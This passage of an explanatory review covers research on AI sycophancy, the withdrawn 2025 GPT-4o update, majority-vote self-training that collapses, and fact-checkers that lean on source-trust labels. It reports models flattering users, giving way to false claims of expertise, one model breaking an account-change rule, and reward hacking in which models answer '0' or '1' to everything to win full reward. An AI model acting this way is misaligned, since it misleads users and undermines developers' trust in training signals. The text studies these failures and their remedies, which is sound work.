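The raters' preference is the same in every row, and only the penalty strength changes. Optimisation amplifies whatever preference the reward contains, so if the raters had instead preferred the correcting answer 60% of the time, the same optimisation would have reduced agreement, to below 1% at a penalty strength of 0.1.

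If the base model almost never endorses a particular error, training has few agreeing answers to strengthen, so the rate of agreement barely rises unless those answers score much higher than the others. Firmly learned knowledge therefore offers some protection.

The exponential also makes the average score a poor guide to whether training will increase agreement. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the agreeing answers score about 0.09 below the corrections on average, because the few bad ones lower the mean. Yet with a penalty strength of 1, agreement still rises from 30% to 37%, because training nearly eliminates the bad answers and makes the others more common. The average score reliably predicts the direction of change only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy very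 close to the base model.

#### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers instructing the model to support the user and 64 instructing it to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average.

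The next experiment used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. These opposite effects from the same selection method support the prediction about direction. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, but that comparison is a weaker test because it doesn't separate the effect of the reward's preference for agreement from the effects of everything else that training changed.

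The 30–40% figure is less certain than the mechanism. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones are often much larger. The two instructions may also have produced answers that differed in tone or length, which can affect reward scores regardless of agreement. One of the sample prompts suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue, so an accurate answer has little to correct.

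#### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its original rate is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\tau\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*₁ is the average exponential weight of the agreeing answers and *m*₀ that of the correcting ones. In the example with uniform scores, λ is 0.41, exactly the advantage that the raters' preference gave to agreement. Subtracting it returns the share of agreeing answers to 30%. Of all policies that keep agreement at or below its original rate, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

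Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but didn't train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar penalty. The correction can't remove sycophancy that the base model already has. It also requires ways to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong. Applying the penalty to every prompt would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

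Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or AI models instead of human raters. That would avoid human bias, but an AI judge's instructions can introduce the same preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, without mentioning sycophancy, asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

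They then trained a small Llama model with 20 pairs of such criteria, with one set in each pair promoting a value and the other promoting its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models whose judges promoted the value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for the opposite criteria and 37.89% for a neutral judge. The difference had the same direction in all 20 pairs and grew during training. But it was only about three percentage points, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

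### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

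The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably favoured agreeable answers. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the votes. The account fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism was the cause.

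OpenAI reported that the new version did well on its standard evaluations and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the new version because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured success partly by the same kind of votes that had been used as a reward in training the update. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the trial. Researchers who train driving policies face a similar problem when they test a policy on held-out recordings, where the misleading cue works as well as it did in training.

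In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the longer account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy as part of its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

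Sycophancy can also affect users in ways that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that it can erode trust in models and reinforce false or harmful beliefs, citing *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Dependence would also distort the feedback developers receive. If people use an assistant more often because it agrees with them, a company that treats frequent use as a sign of quality may reward sycophancy.

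### Current models and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages in which simulated users made claims that were false, contested or impossible to verify, often with emotional pressure or flattery. A grading model judged whether each reply endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that it should have challenged. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models.

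They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.87 points.

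Models were also less likely to correct the users who most needed it. When there was no profile, they agreed inappropriately an average of 34.2% of the time with users who signalled that they weren't open to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with users who seemed very open to it.

These rates measure only half of what the earlier test requires. No message contained a claim that the researchers had labelled as valid, so a model that challenged every user would have scored perfectly.

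### Sensitivity and readiness to concede

In the preprint *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond when a user disagrees with a right answer and with a wrong one. They first asked each model every question four times and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model's was right, and for the right answer if the model's was wrong. The user applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases, such as claiming to be an expert.

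This gives two rates. *H* is how often the model adopts the user's answer when the user is right, and *F* is how often it does so when the user is wrong. Basta and colleagues combine them with two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Sensitivity*, *d′*, measures how much more readily the model concedes to a valid correction than to a false one. *Bias*, *c*, measures its general readiness to concede and is negative for models that give in easily.

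For example, a model that concedes to 84% of users who are right and 16% of users who are wrong has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. A model that concedes less often, to 50% and 2.3% of these users respectively, also has a *d′* of about 2, but its *c* is about 1. The second model makes fewer false concessions, but it is no better at distinguishing users who are right from users who are wrong.

| Model | Concedes when the user is wrong | Concedes when the user is right | *d′* | *c* |
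|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.7% | 90.2% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 92.0% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 98.6% | – | – |

*Results from Basta and colleagues for users who claim expertise. Llama's rates are too close to 100% for reliable estimates of d′ and c.*

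The rate at which models accept valid corrections is misleading on its own. Llama has the highest rate and the two GPT-6 models have the lowest, but Llama also gives way to almost everyone who claims to be an expert, which is close to the always-agree policy in the worked example. When the user asked it to double-check without suggesting another answer, Llama abandoned a correct answer only 4% of the time, so it doesn't simply change its answers at random.

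Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling valid corrections from invalid ones, and their caution led them to reject around four in ten valid corrections. Among the three Ministral models in the table, the largest conceded most often to false claims of expertise, so these results don't suggest that larger models resist better.

Five of the seven models conceded more often when users cited a textbook than when they simply disagreed. Citing a textbook also made four models, including three of those five, worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong. This is surprising because users who were right cited real textbooks and users who were wrong cited invented ones, so a model that recognized the titles could have used them to tell the two groups apart. DeepSeek conceded to 97.3% of the users who cited an invented book and 92.7% of those who cited a real one. More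 forceful wording had little effect on most models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede.

Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a specific argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's false concessions from 97.3% to 10.7%, but it also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 98.6% to 38.0%. GPT-6 Luna's false concessions fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but it accepted only 31.9% of valid corrections, about half as many as before, and its sensitivity didn't reliably improve. The instruction would have looked successful for both models if only false concessions had been counted.

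One weakness of the sensitivity scores is that the questions a model answers correctly differ in difficulty from those it gets wrong, which may affect how readily it gives in to the user. The scores also don't cover questions on which a model is unsure, because the researchers removed those at the start.

In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that could change the email address on an account. The rules allowed this only if a system message reported that the user had entered a valid code. Simulated users again claimed authority, cited sources or repeated their demands. Five of the seven models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without a valid code, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests.

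So the models that gave in most easily on questions of fact held firm when they had a written rule and a reliable signal of whether the user was entitled to the change. Ministral 3 3B was less dependable. In the scenarios kept for analysis, it broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations without a valid code. The user had claimed authority in 45 of those 58.

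## Training a model to match its own majority answer

Some language models are trained to agree with themselves rather than with a user. The model answers the same question many times, and a *majority-vote reward* is given to every answer that matches the most common one. This lets the model train without anyone supplying correct answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally needs an answer key or a program that checks results, and for many questions neither exists.

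### From votes to updates

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a simple version of the method:

1. Take a batch of questions without answers and have the model write many solutions to each. Their batches had 16 questions, with 32 solutions per question.
2. Extract the final answer from every solution and take the most common one as the *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the correct answer.
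3. Give a reward of 1 to each solution whose answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model once so that the rewarded solutions become more likely, then repeat with a new batch.

The updated model generates the answers for the next vote, so the pseudo-label for a question can change during training. Zuo and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time, called *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which trains the model on the test questions without their answers.

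The fourth step needs a rule for turning rewards into an update. A common choice is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which scores each solution against the others for the same question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, write the score of solution *j* to question *i*, called its advantage, as

$$A_{ij}=\frac{r_{ij}-\bar r_i}{s_i},$$

where *r* is the solution's reward and *r̄* the average reward for that question. The divisor *s* is either the standard deviation of those rewards or simply 1. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

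Suppose nine of 20 solutions give one answer, eight give a second and three give others. The average reward is 0.45. With *s* = 1, the nine majority solutions each get an advantage of +0.55 and the other eleven get −0.45, whichever answer is correct. If all 20 agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Shafayat and colleagues used a similar method called RLOO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others.

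### Why voting helps at first

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer among 32 solutions is then right about 97% of the time, so the majority-vote reward is almost the same as a reward from an answer key. As in the homework example, agreement is good evidence here because the wrong solutions are spread over several answers, while the right ones all give the same answer.

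Shafayat and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They trained it on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on three others, all from mathematics competitions. At its best, the vote-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. When trained on either of two sets, 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 older competition problems, it matched the best accuracy of a model trained with correct answers.

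### When the most common answer is wrong

The outcome changes if the errors concentrate on one answer. Suppose the model still gives the right answer with probability 0.40, but gives one wrong answer with probability 0.45 and other answers with probability 0.15. The optimum for a penalised reward, derived in the section on chatbots, multiplies each original probability by an exponential weight. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and a penalty strength of 0.5, the weight for that answer is e², or about 7.4.

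| Answer | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.45 | 7.4 | 0.86 |
| Right answer | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Other answers | 0.15 | 1 | 0.04 |

*Calculated from the assumed probabilities.*

The right answer loses three quarters of its probability, while the share of solutions that match the majority almost doubles. With an answer key and the same penalty, the right answer's probability would have risen to 0.83.

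The table assumes that the vote always finds the model's favourite answer, but with 32 solutions the right answer would win about 38% of the time, counting ties as half. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. These are *bias*, where the model's favourite answer is wrong, and *variation*, where a limited sample happens to favour a different answer. Sampling more solutions reduces only the variation. In this example the favourite is wrong, so more sampling makes the right answer less likely to win, and with 64 solutions it wins the vote only about a third of the time.

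Real training runs often use a penalty far weaker than 0.5. Shafayat and colleagues set theirs at 0.001, which barely restrains the model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not the answer is right.

A weak penalty also lets the model go further and give the same answer to every question. This earns full reward because the reward depends only on agreement among solutions to the same question. Suppose the original model would answer "1" to some question only once in a million attempts. Always giving that answer requires a divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, from the original model. At a penalty strength of 0.001, a divergence of 13.8 incurs a penalty of only 0.014, while the reward can rise by more than half a point.

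### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues observed this on their third training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems. Test accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving. When accuracy collapsed, the training reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by "1". A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

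Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They report that it came to give 0 as its final answer to every problem, and they print two solutions from step 846. In the first, about preparing a sugar solution, the working correctly arrives at 68.4 grams. In the second, about the maximum speed of a wheel, the working contains the correct expression. Both end with the answer 0 and earned the full reward of 1.

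The model evidently could still solve these two problems, but it received full reward while failing, so this is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

A model can also become confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. Almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet the average share of solutions that agreed with the majority climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The loss was clearer on 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

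Whether majority voting helps depends heavily on the model's earlier training. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved when trained to match their own majority answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose.

### How wrong votes can cancel out

These failures make the successes harder to explain. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on the 500 problems in MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues cite from Zuo and colleagues. This gain is puzzling because a vote can only return an answer the model already favours, so training on votes should never correct a question the majority gets wrong.

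Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch. Each question contributes a *gradient*, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. A training step adds these gradients together and applies the total to the parameters, which all the questions share. The team estimates that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest comes from the other questions. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the overall effect depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

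Arrows that point in unrelated directions largely cancel. A hundred of them, each of length 1, typically add up to a length of about 10, whereas a hundred that point the same way add up to 100. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority, and *B* the number of questions in the batch. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors from different questions, and ρ_g the average alignment between the arrows that correct answers would produce. An alignment of 0 means that the directions are unrelated, and 1 means that they are the same. If error arrows are as long as correct ones on average, the formula that Wilson and colleagues derive becomes

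$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

*R* is the length of the part of the update that points in a wrong direction, divided by the length of the update an answer key would give.

| Alignment of errors (ρₑ) | *R* with 16 questions per step | *R* with 256 questions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.94 |

*Calculated with 30% of majorities wrong and ρ_g = 0.02.*

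A larger batch averages out unrelated errors, however many labels are wrong. But if the errors share even a slight common direction, *R* levels off above zero as the batch grows. Majority votes can therefore replace an answer key only if the errors have no common direction across questions.

To test whether this condition holds, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update from votes and the update from correct answers on the same solutions, for five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. After a correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error in every model. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment between errors stayed below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. For correct answers, it was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right.

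They then deliberately corrupted correct rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random did not change the direction of the update. When they flipped 20% based on solution length, using the same rule for every question, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell from about 1 to 0.29. At 30% it was negative, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the right answers.

The cancellation also appears in what a model learns. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training with votes on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. But on all 500 problems, training with votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

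### Do the collapses contradict this?

The two sets of results are compatible, because the condition can hold early in training and fail later. Wilson and colleagues report on 20 steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,100 questions counting repeats. The DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions each, or 6,400 to 9,600 questions on the same count. The difference in training length is therefore smaller in questions than in steps.

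Some warning signs appeared within those 20 steps. The gap between the reward from votes and actual accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15 in the run trained on votes, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the run trained on correct answers. Errors from different steps also had a small common direction, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After step 15, the model's outputs became sharply more random. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse this, but Shafayat and colleagues found that their collapsed model produced very random text.

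Giving the same answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. Every vote for "1" on one question makes "1" more likely on the others, so once a model starts to favour one answer across questions, the errors point in the same direction and no longer cancel. This explanation is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, and neither Shafayat and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues measured the direction of the errors in their runs. Measuring that direction throughout a run that ends in collapse would test the explanation directly.

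An experiment with deliberately wrong labels offers some support. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers in their training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. These labels were fixed before training began, so a model could not increase its reward by drifting towards a single answer. When the labels came from votes taken during training, most of the same models failed. Errors specific to each question can still do harm. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on problems about graphs, which probably made up little of its earlier training.

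The effect of repeating questions is less clear. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to stay unrelated when questions are new and varied, and to build up when questions are repeated. But Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained repeatedly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem, after which the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With a stream of new problems, they suggest, training keeps pushing the model towards a single answer for all of them. Wang and colleagues' model did collapse when trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, but it was much weaker at the start, so it had almost no correct majorities to settle on.

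### Stopping early, freezing labels and choosing easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid collapse, one of which was to stop training before it happened. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so they could find that step using a small set of questions with known answers (1% of DAPO). The method still needs some correct answers, though very few.

Another remedy was to take all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. Because the labels are fixed, the model can't raise its reward by making its answers more uniform. Training was stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak of the ordinary method. But Wilson and colleagues found that although votes from the original model were almost as accurate as current votes, training on them produced much less of the update that correct answers would give.

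The remaining option was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Those questions could be picked without correct answers, by taking the ones on which the original model's majority was largest. Training on them prevented collapse through three passes over the data. Accuracy reached about the same level as when training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The reward quickly settled near 0.9, so the model had little to gain by exploiting it. Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training could still end in collapse.

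### Giving weak majorities less influence

Wang and colleagues keep the difficult questions but make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, doesn't reward single solutions. It forms pairs from one solution that gives the chosen answer and one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the first. For each question it calculates κ, the share of solutions that agree with the majority, and sets a temperature β = 2κ. If the model currently prefers the first solution in a pair with probability ν, the pair's weight is proportional to

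$$\nu^{1/\beta}.$$

If two pairs have ν = 0.8 and ν = 0.4, a nearly unanimous vote puts β close to 2 and gives them 59% and 41% of the weight. (The method skips questions with a fully unanimous vote, because there are no pairs to form.) A weaker vote, with κ = 0.25, lowers β to 0.5 and changes the weights to 80% and 20%. More of the weight is then on the pair that the model already ranks in agreement with the label. That pair needs less change, so the upper limit on the size of the update falls by about a quarter in this example.

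The method also stores the solutions to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote gives a different answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. The table compares PC-Dr.DPO with TTRL and with Co-Reward, which rewards agreement across different versions of the same question.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Co-Reward | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 45.3 |
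| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 46.0 | collapsed | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5 | collapsed | 35.8 | 45.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions at the end of training, from Wang and colleagues. All are instruction-tuned versions.*

These are the method's most favourable results. Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings across all six benchmarks, but every method collapsed in two of those 24. The comparison also changes several things at once. When they used the same temperature for every question and left everything else unchanged, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, another competition set, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

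The size of a majority indicates how stable the vote is, not whether the answer is correct. In the worked example, a wrong answer with 45% of the votes would have reduced influence, but it would have nearly full influence if training still pushed its share to 86%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can, in general, detect a confident wrong majority without outside information. PC-Dr.DPO did not prevent the smallest model from collapsing on AIME 2025.

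### Looking at the reasoning

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes rewarding consistent reasoning paths instead of final answers that match. This might help in cases like that of the science model, which answered 0 although its working led to 68.4 grams. A reward that required the answer to follow from the working would not have given it full marks.

Rahman and colleagues provide indirect evidence that sound reasoning matters. They used another language model to judge whether solutions logically supported their answers, and models whose solutions did so more often learned better from weak rewards. They then trained a base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 solutions with full reasoning. After this, the model could improve when rewarded for matching its majority answer, and it improved more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training it on the same questions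 without the reasoning did not enable this improvement. However, they changed the model before reinforcement learning and did not reward the quality of its reasoning.

Consistency is still self-agreement. A model with a firm misconception can reason from it to the same wrong answer every time, and rewarding consistent paths would then reinforce the error.

### Checking votes with tools

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from outside the model. A second language model, the verifier, translates each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets extra votes, usually five instead of one.

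In the earlier group of 20 solutions, suppose the answer with nine votes is wrong and the one with eight is right. If two of the nine and four of the eight pass the check, the wrong answer gets 2 × 5 + 7 = 17 votes and the right one gets 4 × 5 + 4 = 24. The check doesn't have to be very accurate to reverse a close vote, as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Liao and colleagues' verifier was correct about 73% of the time, and giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed.

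With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for TTRL and 7.7% before training. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain over TTRL is one and a half problems on average. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 73.0% to 74.6%, but the method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested. Part of the gain on AIME 2024 came from the verifier's own judgement, since accuracy was still 18.3% when the verifier couldn't run code.

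The effect was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The original model solved 52.1% of them. TTRL reduced this to 48.6%, while the new method, with a logic solver in place of Python, raised it to 78.5%. Once the verifier has translated such a puzzle correctly, a solver can check it exactly.

The safeguard depends on the quality of that translation. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with just 0.5 billion parameters and little ability to write code, its mistakes gave extra votes to wrong solutions, and the pseudo-labels became less stable than with plain voting.

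## Fact-checking agents that follow the label on the source

A program that checks claims against web pages can look up a rating of a page's publisher, but it usually can't test whether the page is right by running it, as it could with code. Developers increasingly attach these ratings to the evidence as labels, such as HIGH or LOW trust, and ask a language model to take them into account. The labels are useful because reputable sources are right more often, but a label can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might change it.

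*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) introduces TRUSTSWAP, a counterfactual test of how models use these labels. The test swaps the HIGH and LOW labels, leaves every text and source name unchanged, and compares the model's outputs before and after.

### What a trust label should change

The model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's web domain and a trust label. It gives a verdict (SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NEI, for "not enough information"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no request for more searching. Su and colleagues judge these outputs by a rule they call a contract, under which the content of the evidence decides the verdict and the labels adjust only the confidence and the search request. They argue that a label is not a property of the text and may be wrong, and that the model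 can already express doubt about a source through its other two outputs.

They also consider a weaker contract, which lets the model switch to NEI when its sources have poor ratings but still counts a switch between SUPPORTS and REFUTES as an error. This might suit an organisation that passes abstentions to human fact-checkers, but a system that publishes its verdicts directly needs the stricter contract.

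To calculate when a label should matter, suppose that sources labeled HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW are right 90%, 75% and 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the claim is equally likely to be true or false before any evidence.

| Evidence | Chance the claim is true, original labels | Chance after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two HIGH sources support it | 99% | 69% |
| A HIGH source supports it, a LOW source refutes it | 86% | 14% |
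| A HIGH source supports it, a MEDIUM source refutes it | 75% | 33% |

*Calculated from the assumed reliabilities. The swap leaves MEDIUM labels unchanged.*

When the sources agree, worse labels should lower confidence but never reverse the verdict, as long as even LOW sources do better than chance. When they disagree, a careful reader would side with the more reliable source and so change sides after the swap. The contract forbids this change, so the contract is a choice about how a system should behave rather than a rule of good reasoning.

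Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, found some benefit from giving models information about sources. They built CONFACT, a set of claims on which web sources conflict. Adding a description of each source's record raised accuracy from 71.4% to 73.2% for Llama 3.1 and from 77.6% to 79.9% for Mistral. But the right answer to 486 of the 611 questions was "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 79.5%. Macro-F1, which weights both answers equally, rose by about two points for each model. Ranking the evidence partly by credibility lowered Llama's accuracy because, Ge and colleagues argue, credible sources don't always have the most relevant evidence.

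### Swapping the labels

TRUSTSWAP contains 1,584 claims: 984 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, 400 from CONFACT and 200 from SciFact, which covers scientific papers. Su and colleagues ran each dataset with two prompts, a neutral one that explains the labels without advice and one that states the contract. Their main setting is AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning, and Veri-R1, a smaller fact-checker that another team had trained.

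The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, counting only claims on which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. The models always chose the most probable next word, so any difference between the two outputs came from the labels.

One example tested the claim that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and both pieces of evidence were figures from the agency's own website. With HIGH labels, the trained 4B model answered SUPPORTS with a confidence of 0.95. With LOW labels, it answered NEI with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5 and output a request for more searching. Under the stricter contract, only the change of verdict was wrong.

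| Model | Verdicts that change | Reversals | Switches to or from NEI | Change in confidence | Change in search requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% | −14.3 | +17.6 |

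*Su and colleagues' results in the main setting, with rounding. The last two columns give percentage points for evidence with HIGH but no LOW labels, where the swap lowers trust.*

Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across all models, datasets and prompts. The one exception was a comparison of only ten pairs, for Veri-R1. But the swap alone changed between 4% and 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, depending on the setting, and between 16% and 50% of Veri-R1's.

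The count of 49 successes reflects only the direction of each change, not its size. In the main setting, the 4B models' search requests rose by about as much as their verdicts changed, so the same few claims could account for both. Search requests and verdicts differ more clearly with the prompt that states the contract, where lowering the labels raised the untrained 8B model's search requests by 73.6 percentage points, while the swap changed only 15.8% of its confident verdicts.

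Reversals are errors under either contract. Su and colleagues argue that no weighing of sources by reliability could explain most of them, because 74% of the trained 4B model's reversals came from evidence with no LOW labels. In such evidence, the swap lowers every HIGH source together. But the evidence can also include MEDIUM or unrated sources, which become more trustworthy relative to the lowered ones, as in the last row of the calculation above.

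Some reversals may also have little to do with trust. Evidence sets with HIGH but no LOW labels make up 74% of all labelled sets in the main setting, so reversals were about as common in them as in other sets. This would happen if some verdicts were so close that any small change to the prompt could reverse them. Replacing the labels with synonyms would show how often that happens. Switches to NEI follow the meaning of the labels much more closely, since 95% of the trained 4B model's switches to NEI came from evidence where the swap lowered trust.

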